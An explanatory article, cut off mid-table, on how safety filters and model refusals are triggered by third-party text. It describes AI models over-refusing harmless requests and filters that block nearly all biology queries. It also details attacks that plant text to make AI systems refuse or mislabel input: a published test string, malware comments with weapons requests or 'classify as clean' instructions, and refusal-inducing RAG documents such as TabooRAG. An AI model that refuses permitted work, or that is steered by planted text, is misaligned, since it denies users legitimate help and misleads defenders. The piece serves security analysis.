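# Who triggered the safety filter? Tracing blocks to users or to third-party text, and appealing them

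## What does a safety filter read, and who can cause it to block?

AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply. The companies that offer them often also run a safety filter, a separate and usually smaller classifier that reads the model's input or output, scores it for harmfulness, and stops the exchange if the score is too high. Providers add this filter because the strongest models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and no provider has yet trained a model that refuses every such request.

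Users write only part of the text the filter checks. Assistants now also read web pages, attached files, e-mails and search results, and other people wrote much of that text. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers the company's models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says the automated checks review everything the model reads, "so a block can be triggered by content you didn't type". The blocked request still came from the user's account, and somebody has to work out whose text triggered the filter.

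### How one request becomes a context

Suppose a user preparing for a hospital board meeting attaches a budget, the minutes of the last meeting and a review article on vaccine research, and types, "Summarise these three files, one paragraph each." She has not opened the review, which includes a passage describing how researchers grew a dangerous pathogen.

Before the model responds, the application assembles its context, which is all the text the model receives at that moment. Here the context has at least five segments, or parts that each come from a single source: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer who built the application), the user's sentence, and the three files. In a longer conversation, the context would also include the earlier turns. The model's answer joins the context as the model writes it, because a language model writes piece by piece and each new piece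 depends on everything before it.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as one continuous stream of tokens (words and fragments of words), which special tags divide into roles such as system, user, assistant and tool. A role tag records the channel through which text arrived, which is a poor guide to who wrote it. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, the "user" role covers input from end users but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". So if the application pastes the review into the user's message, the pathogen passage carries the same tag as the user's own sentence. If the application fetches the review through a tool, the passage arrives as tool output.

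Roles exist mainly to settle whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI, developers and users can all give instructions, each with a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule from the 2024 version that requires the model to treat instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information and not obey them. This helps against a file that contains instructions, but not against one that merely contains a paragraph on growing a pathogen. Ye and colleagues also found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, so role tags constrain models less than their designers intended.

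### Refusals, filters and account penalties

Three different things can now go wrong for the user, and all of them tend to go by the name of "getting blocked".

A refusal is the model itself declining to answer, and it comes from the model's training. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should follow users and developers except in certain categories, where it should refuse or give a safer, partial answer. Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless material. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening genetic sequences for danger, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 38% of the harmless sequences and 83% of the toxin sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7% and 76%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. Sonnet and Opus refused toxin sequences much more often than harmless ones, but the study warns against treating a refusal as a finding that the sequence was dangerous,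 since a model can refuse without having screened anything.

A safety filter can stop an exchange regardless of what the model was about to write. The filter computes a score, and if the score is above a threshold, the provider cuts off the answer or passes the request to a weaker model (Anthropic calls this a fallback). According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, software that calls the model gets the stop reason "refusal" when the filters have blocked a request and no fallback model has answered it. A developer's log can therefore show a refusal even though the main model never declined the request.

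An account penalty (a warning, restriction or ban) falls on the person. A provider may also treat some accounts with more suspicion without formally penalizing them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" among the things the company uses to refine its safeguards and block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic does not list the signals or say whether past blocks are among them. If they are, a file that somebody else wrote could affect how the system treats the user's next request. A filter can stop a dangerous exchange without anyone deciding who was at fault, but a penalty is hard to defend without that decision.

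### How a deployed filter reaches its score

Anthropic has published more detail than most about a filter built for live use. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, described in January 2025, used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the model's output. The company trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to stop. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the prompt that led to it.

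The production version works in two stages. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum over the main model's internal activations, scores every exchange while the model is writing. If that score passes a threshold, a second classifier (a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5) scores the exchange too, and the system combines the results:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. With invented numbers, a probe score of 3.0 and a classifier score of 1.0 give 1.65 + 0.45 = 2.10. The filter would block that exchange with a cut-off of 2.0 but allow it with a cut-off of 2.2, so the outcome can change even if the user's files stay the same.

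Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode, scoring live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the scores, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries. The difference matters little in practice because false positives, meaning blocks of something harmless, cannot exceed the 0.05% of traffic that all blocks make up. Anthropic's summary gives an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but in the paper's comparison a newer implementation of the old two-classifier design was already at 0.073%.

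The one-in-2,000 rate doesn't fit the user with the review article, because it averages over everything people ask Claude, and most of that has nothing to do with biology. Error rates can vary widely with the type of question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first-generation filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% of questions from an expert-level one. Filters have improved since then, but providers also choose to block harmless requests in risky fields. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic. It calls the probably harmless requests that the filter still stops a "safety margin". An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests,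 mostly for everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the filter, so a request to summarize a vaccine review could be either blocked or allowed.

The same trade-off appears in computer security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new, stricter classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Longer conversations give a safety filter more chances to raise a false alarm. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes the same effect for the emotion classifiers it ran over conversations, where longer conversations collect more false positives if one flagged message flags the whole conversation. If each check has a false-positive rate p and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.05% and an invented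 n of 100, that is about 4.9%. An agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) can easily go through a hundred checks in an afternoon. Real errors are not independent, however, because a passage that stays in the context is scored again at every turn.

### Why the score does not carry an author

The training data explain most of this. Each example that Cunningham and colleagues used is a sequence of tokens, x₁ to x_T, with a single label y, which is 1 if the exchange as a whole contains harmful content that calls for a refusal and 0 otherwise. At each position t, the probe estimates the probability that y = 1 given the tokens so far. No variable records who wrote a token. The tokens may include role tags, and a classifier could learn to make some use of them, but training on this label never rewards it for distinguishing the user's words from the review's.

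The position at which the filter's score crosses the threshold gives limited information about who caused the block. Suppose the score stays below the threshold while the filter reads the three files, then crosses it halfway through the model's summary of the review. The model wrote the words at that point, but it was paraphrasing a passage that a scientist wrote and the user attached.

Designers accepted this because attackers had learned to split a harmful request across innocent-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in a code that only made sense next to the prompt. Reading the prompt and response together cut the rate of serious failures in adversarial testing from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts. Scoring each segment alone could reveal more about which source triggered a block, but the filter would again miss some of these attacks.

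Joint reading also makes the verdict on one segment depend on its neighbours, even when nobody is attacking. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents from a collection and adds them to the context. The study used five openly available models as filters: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. It compared each filter's verdict on a query alone with its verdict on the same query plus five Wikipedia extracts. On harmless queries, the verdict changed in about 14% of cases. In around a third of those, the filter passed the query alone but flagged it as unsafe when the extracts were added.

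Most of the other flips corrected a mistake, because encyclopedia text tends to make these filters more likely to answer "safe". The queries came from test sets built to provoke overblocking, so flips would probably be less common in ordinary traffic. Still, text that wasn't written to influence a filter changed the outcome. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced the flips only modestly, and for four of the five input filters it raised the share of flips that were errors.

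### Author, intent and cause

When a block is recorded on the user's account, a reviewer could be asking who wrote the dangerous text, who wanted a harmful result, or which text caused the block. These questions are easy to confuse, and the three-file request shows that they can have different answers. In every row below, the user types the same sentence, the pathogen passage is identical, and that passage triggers the filter.

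| What happened | Who wrote the passage | Who wanted harm |
|---|---|---|
| The review is an ordinary article and the user wants a summary | The review's authors | Nobody |
| The user hopes the summary will spell out the method, for use in an attack | The review's authors | The user |
| An outsider slipped the passage into the shared copy so that assistants would stop on it | The outsider | The outsider, who wanted the block itself |
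| The user is a virologist and wrote the review | The user | Nobody |

The filter receives identical text in all four cases, so it gives them the same score. No improvement in the classifier will separate them, because they differ only in facts outside the text. Anthropic makes a similar point about penetration testing and other risky security work, where legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

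Cause is the easiest of the three questions to answer, because it concerns the system and not anyone's mind. The trigger is the text without which the filter would not have blocked, and in principle one can look for it by removing text and running the filter again. More than one piece of text may be necessary for the block. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the full request scores 0.86 (all the numbers here are invented). Without the pathogen passage, the request scores 0.04. If the passage stays in but the user asks only for the titles of the three files, it scores 0.62. The passage and the request for a summary were therefore both necessary, so the user contributed to the block by making an entirely reasonable request.

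The trigger can also be in the developer's system prompt, which the user usually cannot see or edit. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* advises developers to keep system prompts simple, because long ones with intricate conditional logic may look like attempts to hide something.

Getting the answer wrong can lose the user work, because the block stops the summaries of the budget and the minutes as well as the summary of the review. In Claude's own apps a weaker model normally takes over, but Anthropic warns that the filter may fire again if the user switches back while the original request is still in the conversation, and suggests editing the previous message. That advice helps someone who typed the trigger, but is not much use if the trigger is on page 14 of an attachment she hasn't read. She may also pay for the attempt, because Anthropic charges for requests that its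 biology filter stops before any output, a policy it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

A provider may also keep a record of blocks. If it counts them per account without checking where the triggering text came from, a toxicologist or security analyst whose job involves reading hazardous documents will look much like someone probing the filter.

Anyone who can get text in front of an assistant has some power to stop it from responding. An attacker can plant text that triggers the safety filter, so that it blocks another person's request. The model doesn't need to obey the text or reveal anything. People have already tried this outside the laboratory with web pages and files.

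## How has text planted in web pages and files stopped AI systems in practice?

The most reliable planted trigger so far has been a test string that Anthropic published in its documentation for developers. The string, a fixed run of characters, made Claude stop when it appeared in the context. Outsiders worked out that it had the same effect from inside a web page or a file.

### Anthropic's test string

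Many applications show an answer on screen while the model is still writing it. From Claude 4 onward, Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway. The application then has no message to show the user and must handle the unfinished text. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string let developers test how their software handled this without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's policies.

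Claude reacted to the string regardless of who wrote it. Frichette lists several ways it could get into a context: a form field that the application pastes into a prompt, a document in a RAG collection, a log that a tool returns, or a group chat where one participant can add it to the shared history. An attacker didn't need the victim's password or any technical skill.

The failure also tended to last, because the application resends the earlier turns with every new message. Suppose a user's third message asks Claude about a web page that contains the string. That request fails. If she then asks about something else, her fourth request still includes the page, so it fails too, as does every request after it. Anthropic advised developers to reset the context after a refusal. Frichette warns that if an application stored its conversations and replayed them without a reset, a single planted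 string could disable it until an operator intervened.

Some site owners wanted this effect. The blogger Aphyr, who was getting a lot of machine-written spam, put the string on every page of the blog to keep Claude out. Claude often used a stored copy of a page instead of fetching a new one, so it could miss a newly added string for days. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside the HTML tag that marks computer code. Once it took effect, anyone who asked Claude about the blog saw a notice that the chat had paused because Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had "flagged this chat". Most people who read that would look for the problem in their own messages.

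Other people had a stronger motive than keeping out spam. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers a company that submits a design document or source code for automated assessment with the string hidden in a footer or comment. In many such systems, the model's first output determines which checks run next. If the model stops at once, the system runs no checks and collects no evidence, but the record can look like a normal completion. Olejnik recommends marking the document "assessment incomplete" and trying again by another route.

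In that example, the party under assessment plants the string and the assessor's account gets the block. Frichette describes the reverse, in which a customer of a shared service plants the string in their own session so that a compliance bot can't act on the session. Finding the string in a document therefore doesn't prove that the account holder is innocent, and someone still has to ask how the document got there and who gained from the stop.

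### Twelve hours on a Wikipedia talk page

Tom, an AI agent built on Claude that runs on a program called NanoClaw, has described one attack in detail. In March 2026, Tom was fetching its own Wikipedia talk page on a schedule. Wikipedia editors use talk pages to leave messages for one another, and anyone with an account can write on them. Someone posted the test string on Tom's page with a remark that it was time to test "the claude killswitch". After that, every scheduled run that fetched the page failed.

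According to *The Refusal String Attack*, a post published under the agent's name, finding the cause took twelve hours of debugging. The dead sessions left no error message, so they looked the same as a timeout, a rate limit or a bug. The first clue, a set of usage policy violations in the logs, misleadingly suggested that the agent had been doing something wrong. Tom and its human maintainer, Bryan, responded by removing the agent's Wikipedia task.

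That should have worked, because the string was on Wikipedia. But the sessions kept failing, probably because the agent's context still held the page from earlier runs. Bryan later had to clear it. When removing a suspected source changes nothing, that is normally evidence that the source isn't the cause. Here, the removal only kept out new copies of the string, while an old copy kept triggering the block. According to the post, this made the rest of the search harder.

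The log entries correctly recorded that a policy check had fired. But any account penalty based on them would have fallen on the agent's operator rather than the person who planted the string, who may not have had an account with the provider.

Tom's post is the only first-hand account of the case, but the mechanism matches what Frichette and Aphyr found separately. To fix the problem, Bryan cleared the old context and changed the code to replace the string before the text reaches the model. Tom also submitted a patch to NanoClaw that does the same to the results of every web fetch and search. He also suggests fetching pages in a separate process, so that a bad page can stop the fetch without stopping the rest of the agent.

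It also compares the string to the EICAR test file, harmless text that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can check their scanner is working. But people run EICAR on their own machines, whereas a stranger had left this string for Tom to find.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed Claude by May 2026 so that the string no longer had any effect. This ended the easiest version of the attack, which was also the easiest to defend against because a program can find and delete a fixed string by exact match. Ordinary text about weapons can also trigger a block, and an attacker can keep rewording it.

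### Weapons text in the Hades packages

Frichette lists a malware case among the uses of the test string already seen in the wild. A month after the patch, a much larger campaign used ordinary language for the same purpose.

Python programmers install ready-made packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection where attackers sometimes upload malware. Security companies check new uploads, and some now use a language model to read suspicious code. In June 2026 one of these companies, Socket, found a series of malicious packages that stole passwords and access keys from developers' machines. The series is called Hades after the Greek underworld references in the attackers' online storage, as SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* explains. Socket first found 37 malicious files, and its *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics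 and MCP Developers* added another 23, for a total of 60 files across 37 packages.

The trick uses comments, which are notes in code that programmers write for human readers and the computer skips. In *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, Raj (2026) analyzed the main file of one package for the security company Endor Labs. The first 99 lines are a single comment, written as a fake classified briefing with a request for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. The comment doesn't affect how the malicious code runs, which starts on line 101.

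A scanner that sends the beginning of the file to a language model therefore sends the weapons request first. According to Socket, a poorly built scanner might refuse, get confused, or classify the file before reaching the malware.

StepSecurity, another security company, described the same comment differently. It reported that the comment contained instructions for the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and write a favorable report. StepSecurity and Raj both described version 0.8.101 of a package called ensmallen, so they were not looking at different packages. The part of the comment that Raj reproduces does contain a request for weapons instructions, but the whole comment is 99 lines long and could include both.

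The disagreement matters because the two kinds of text cause different failures, which Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) separates. Instructions to call the package clean produce a false verdict, and the scanner's records show a normal scan. A weapons request makes the scanner refuse to analyze the file, so there is no verdict. That helps the attacker only if the system treats a missing verdict as a pass, so Zscaler advises that a scanner that refuses to analyze a file should escalate it "and never clear it".

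### Did any scanner stop?

Neither Socket nor Raj describes a scanner that the Hades comment stopped. Socket calls the comment a practical trick against systems that rely on a language model first, but "not a magical bypass". Tools that match known patterns in code or watch what a program does are unaffected. The attackers also uploaded their packages with a JavaScript program that no normal Python publisher uses, which Raj calls an immediate red flag. All six packages Raj studied were in quarantine within 30 minutes.

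Half an hour was still long enough to do damage, because stolen data began arriving in the attackers' GitHub account about 20 minutes after publication. An attacker in that position would gain something even from a temporary delay, such as a refusal that left the file waiting an hour for a human reviewer.

Socket's report includes a sound analysis of one malicious package by the company's own AI scanner, but the analysis can't settle the question because that package shipped without the file that contains the comment.

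*Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs* (2026) describes the closest thing to a field test, which a blogger ran in July. The blogger wrote a draft post about Hades that included a passage modeled on the comment, put it at an unlisted address, and asked Claude to summarize it. Neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5 did so, and the screen showed a notice that the model's safeguards had flagged the message. Anthropic had disabled the test string two months earlier, so ordinary language could still trigger the safeguards.

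The test was small and not well controlled. The blogger had added his own sentence urging any AI reader to explain how to build a bomb, and he didn't test the post without the weapons material. Claude was also acting as a general assistant reading a web page, with none of the setup a malware scanner would have.

Results on code are less favorable to the attacker. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed inert planted text, including weapons-related strings, as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests, but it refused when readable functions behaved like real malware. This may not conflict with *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs*, because the blogger's notice points to a safety filter, while the Opus result concerns the model's own reading of the file. A model can recognize a comment as a trick and carry on, while a separate filter can still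 score the same comment as dangerous and end the exchange. Smaller models may refuse more readily, since *Acoda* (2026) got refusals in some, but fewer than half, of the outputs from two small code models by planting a labeled example of an attack.

### GuardBreaker

*GuardBreaker* (2026), from the security company ESET, describes the next known case. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used a script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. One of the script's comments asks for help building a nuclear weapon, a technique ESET named GuardBreaker.

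*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group usually goes after transport and energy companies and hands promising targets to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's cyber emergency team documented the chain of infection in July, and ESET drew attention to the comment at the end of August.

UAC-0099's planted text was only a sentence or two of clumsy English, compared with the 99 lines Hades used. Writing it took the group almost no effort, so its use isn't much evidence that it works. ESET describes the attackers' aim but doesn't name a scanner that stopped. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defenses to include an AI system. This fits the group's earlier behavior, since its malware had already checked for well-known analysis programs such as IDA and Wireshark.

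ESET classes GuardBreaker as a very simple form of prompt injection, an attack that reaches a model through the material it is processing. The label is fair but can suggest the wrong remedy. The standard advice is to keep untrusted material separate from instructions so that the model won't obey it. But UAC-0099 wanted a refusal, and the comment may still trigger a separate safety filter even if the model itself would have continued. A study by She and colleagues found that telling filters to ignore documents helps only modestly.

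The more dependable fix is to prevent a refusal from deciding the outcome. Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's AI work, told Markovic that AI analysis needs other layers behind it, such as running the file in isolation and watching what it does. He added that some of these may be cheaper and more reliable than solving every problem with a complex model. They would also catch variations of the attack that don't involve refusals. ESET mentions a JavaScript package whose author repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before it reached the malicious script.

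### What Talos counted

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, is the broadest count so far. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In Talos's tests, the most effective tricks produced the result the attacker wanted about 35% of the time.

That figure describes a class Fetterman defines as "malware that embeds natural-language instructions to influence automated analysis", not the chance that a weapons request stops a scanner. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is typical. It gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and it opens with a two-line comment in which the attacker tells AI systems that the file is harmless, needs no analysis and only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so. The attacker wants the model to finish its work and return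 the wrong answer.

The 35% figure therefore applies to the kind of text that StepSecurity described in Hades. It is weak evidence about GuardBreaker, where the attacker wants no answer at all. The figure also comes from the best techniques, so the typical planted instruction presumably does worse.

A third is still a high success rate for two lines of text that anyone can copy. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared, Talos found the same comment word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors.

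Talos says the text used in this attack also makes it detectable. A malware author can encrypt the malicious code but has to leave the message to the model in plain text so the model can read it, which means defenders can read it too. Such text is suspicious because programmers have little legitimate reason to tell an AI that their file needs no checking, or to put a request for a nuclear weapon above a block of scrambled code. Talos searches for this language to find new samples, and Fetterman recommends building scanners that treat any text inside a sample "as evidence, never as instruction".

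The argument also applies to refusals. A safety filter that stops on a GuardBreaker comment has in effect found the suspicious text, and a scanner could report that finding instead of stopping. The analyst shouldn't be penalized either, because the comment is evidence against whoever wrote the script, not the person who submitted it for inspection. Fetterman's colleague Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, argues that defenders need to be able to customize the guardrails on the AI systems they use.

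Plain text can always be detected in principle, but somebody has to look for it, and attackers can keep changing the wording. Planted text is weaker evidence of malice outside malware. Aphyr put the test string on a blog to keep Claude away, and the blogger who tested Claude in July included weapons text because that was the post's subject. A filter could correctly flag both pages even though neither author was trying to hide an attack.

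## How often does planted text cause refusals in experiments?

The incidents show that planted text can stop an AI system, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody knows how many systems read the same text and kept working. Researchers have measured rates in the laboratory since 2024. Their results range from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending mostly on the model and the claims in the text.

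### A trigger in the user's own message

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked whether an attacker could make a filter block nearly everything one person sends. Their attacker can't tamper with the provider's servers but can change a file on the victim's computer. Many programs that call a language model wrap the user's words in a prompt template, which is stock text kept in a settings file. An attacker could alter that file through a software flaw or trick the user into downloading a doctored template.

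The attacker adds a short string to the template. An automated search finds this string by starting from an openly harmful request and repeatedly changing it, favoring shorter and less obviously harmful versions that the filter still blocks. Strings of about 30 characters caused Meta's Llama Guard 3 to block over 97% of harmless requests, which included math problems and programming questions. That search used the filter's internal parameters. Without access to them, the attack still caused about 85% of harmless requests to be blocked when the string was at the start or end of the request.

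Chat models were much less vulnerable. GPT-4o refused at most 16% of requests under the same kind of attack, and strings built for Llama Guard 3 almost never worked on GPT-4o (0.7%). Among the filters, the attack succeeded about 20 percentage points more often on the newer Llama Guard 3 than on the original Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing countermeasures. Both weakened the attack, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of the requests it was supposed to stop.

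For attribution, the position of the string matters more than the success rate. The user's program combines the template with the user's words before sending them, so the trigger arrives inside the user's turn, from the user's account and computer. With only the label "user message", a reader would know the correct channel but blame the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues advise anyone who sees many failed requests to check their own setup by hand, but someone who has just read a policy violation notice probably wouldn't think to do that.

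### Documents that block one question

The other early experiments put the trigger in a document. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) considered a RAG system that draws on a collection outsiders can add to, such as customer reviews. The attacker adds a single document to try to stop the system from answering one particular question. A business might do this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary.

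To cause a refusal, a planted document must first be retrieved. A RAG system turns the question and every document into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and fetches the documents nearest to the question, five in this study, so the planted document has to resemble the question closely enough to be among them. It must then make the model decline, even though the other four documents are genuine and may contain the answer.

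Shafran and colleagues wrote the second part of the document by trial and error, swapping words and keeping the changes that moved the system's reply closer to a refusal. The attacker needed no inside knowledge of the system but had to query it repeatedly. On six small and medium-sized open models, the documents blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had answered before.

The attack was fragile. Documents built for one model blocked only 0 to 13% of questions on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker also had to know the exact wording of the question, because rewording it cut the success rate to 2 to 16%. The optimized text was mostly gibberish, which is easy to detect with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The planted documents had an average perplexity of about 291, compared with 16 for ordinary ones.

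They also tested StruQ, a defense that trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. It reduced the success rate of planted documents that contained an explicit order to refuse, but raised that of the optimized documents in eight of nine settings. The test used only 20 questions, so the increases may be partly noise, but it gives no reason to think that a model trained to ignore orders in documents will also ignore other reasons to refuse. SecAlign, another training method, reduced the success rate of both kinds of document to 20% or less.

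*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that needs no trial and error because the attacker never has to query the target. The attacker plants an openly harmful request in a document, together with text that steers the model's attention toward it. The model then refuses the harmful request instead of answering the user. Hades and GuardBreaker use a similar approach. One MutedRAG document can cover several similar questions if the attacker knows how the retrieval works.

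MutedRAG worked very well on the models of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, it blocked between 65% and 97% of questions across eight models, including 79% on GPT-4. On two other question sets, the range was 25% to 69%. Rewording the user's question didn't prevent the refusals, and fetching more documents made the attack slightly more successful. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, did separate the planted documents from ordinary ones.

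### TabooRAG and claims of risk

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, first posted in March 2026 and since revised) describes a newer attack called TabooRAG, which plants one document per question. The document reads like an encyclopedia entry or a legal notice and presents the answer as risky to give. If the question asks who somebody is, for instance, the document might describe an invented court order that protects the person's identity. The document contains no gibberish, harmful request or instruction to the model.

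A language model drafts the document, and a stand-in system that the attacker controls checks whether it would be retrieved and whether it causes a refusal. If a draft fails, the model tries again. The attacker never contacts the target system. The process takes about nine model calls per question, compared with nearly 4,000 for the method of Shafran and colleagues.

Li and colleagues tested nine models on 200 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and MS-MARCO, a set of real web searches. They classed 508 of the 600 questions as far from any sensitive topic. They also ran the earlier attacks on the same models and questions, so the results are directly comparable, unlike the figures in the original papers. The table gives the range across the three question sets for one older model and for GPT-5.2. The last column adds Prompt-Guard, a small Meta classifier that screens new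 uploads for planted instructions.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with upload screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized text (Shafran and colleagues) | 29.6–63.7% | 19.5–25.2% | 4.6–6.5% |
| Openly harmful request (Suo and colleagues) | 68.4–74.8% | 2.0–5.6% | 0–3.1% |
| Warning with an order to refuse (WDoS) | 20.8–94.7% | 8.5–87.7% | 0–1.3% |
| Claim of risk, no order (TabooRAG) | 53.0–61.6% | 68.5–94.5% | 67.8–76.0% |

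The openly harmful request nearly stopped working on newer models. Size doesn't seem to explain the drop. Llama-3-8B is much smaller than GPT-5.2 as well as older, but MutedRAG also blocked only 4% to 12% of questions on Ministral-3-8B, which is about the same size as Llama-3-8B and came out in late 2025. Newer models seem to have learned that a bomb request in an unrelated document isn't what the user wants.

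By contrast, TabooRAG was more effective against GPT-5.2 than against Llama-3-8B. Across all 27 combinations of model and question set, its success rate after screening averaged 62.1%, compared with 37.1% for the best competing attack in each combination.

Newer models don't always ignore crude triggers. WDoS, an attack from an earlier benchmark called SafeRAG, contains an explicit order to refuse, yet it blocked 87.7% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-5.2. Like TabooRAG, it also includes a warning about the specific question the user asked. The order makes WDoS easy to screen out, but the model still refused because of the warning.

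It helps to separate the two jobs of a planted document:

P(blocked) = P(retrieved) × P(refusal, given retrieval)

For TabooRAG on NQ with GPT-5.2, the system retrieved the planted document for 82.4% of questions and the attack succeeded on 76.3%, which implies that the model refused about 93% of the time when the document was retrieved. The system retrieved MutedRAG's documents more often (94.4%), but they then caused a refusal only about 6% of the time. It retrieved WDoS's documents for just 36.1% of NQ questions, but about 69% of those retrievals led to a refusal.

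A planted document could also succeed by pushing the document with the answer out of the top five. To rule this out, Li and colleagues put every document known to contain the answer back into the context. TabooRAG still made GPT-5.2 refuse 77.8% of NQ questions.

The GPT-5.2 figures may be inflated because GPT-5.2 also wrote the planted documents, and a model may be unusually susceptible to text it wrote. When the weaker Qwen3-32B wrote them, the attack succeeded on GPT-5.2 between 56% and 69% of the time, which is lower but still far above MutedRAG. Li and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2. The attacker also has to guess the question in advance, so TabooRAG could suppress the answer to a predictable question about a company or a person but couldn't shut down an assistant altogether.

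### What counts as a success

Li and colleagues count any failure to answer, as long as the system had answered the question before the attack and then retrieved the planted document. This includes "I don't know", which their prompt told the models to say when the documents held no answer. That reply could mean the document had merely confused the model.

To check whether the "I don't know" replies were refusals, the researchers reran the requests behind 212 of them without the instruction that prescribed the wording. The model explicitly refused 206 of these requests. So most of the "I don't know" replies were refusals, and the headline rates are probably not much inflated. People also checked 17,300 of the automated judgments and found error rates below 1%.

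However, a user who sees a refusal disguised as "I don't know" has no reason to suspect that a safety mechanism was involved, so they don't appeal. The provider may also have no record of a block. This makes the attack harder to notice than the test string on Tom's talk page, which left policy violations in the logs.

The experiments with planted documents also measured refusals by the model itself. Only Zhang and colleagues attacked separate safety filters, and their trigger was in the user's message. I would not expect a filter trained to detect material about weapons or pathogens to react to a document that describes an imaginary court order.

 

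### Why one document works on many models

TabooRAG's documents transfer between models far better than the earlier ones did. Li and colleagues built documents against each of the nine models and tested each set on all nine. On NQ, the success rate was at least 42% for every pairing, and documents built against the small Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2.

Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity": developers train their models to avoid similar categories of risk, so a reason to refuse that works on one model tends to work on the others. They checked whether the models failed on the same questions. Across 330 cases in which the system had retrieved the planted document, a single shared pattern accounted for 36.6% of the variation in which models refused which questions. In simulations where each model kept its own success rate but failed independently, the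 figure was almost always below about 15%.

This is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but weaker evidence that safety training causes it. The models also learned from much of the same text, and a reader with no safety training might hesitate after seeing a court order. Shafran and colleagues had looked for a link between safety scores and vulnerability, and found one on the DecodingTrust benchmark but not consistently on others.

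### Defenses against TabooRAG

Li and colleagues first tried perplexity, which had exposed the earlier attacks. It failed because TabooRAG's documents are ordinary prose and score about the same as genuine ones. Li and colleagues then tested six other defenses with GPT-5.2 as the target. The figures are the attack's success rates, so a lower figure means a better defense.

| Defense | How it works | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
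|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Prompt-Guard | Removes retrieved passages that look like injections | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
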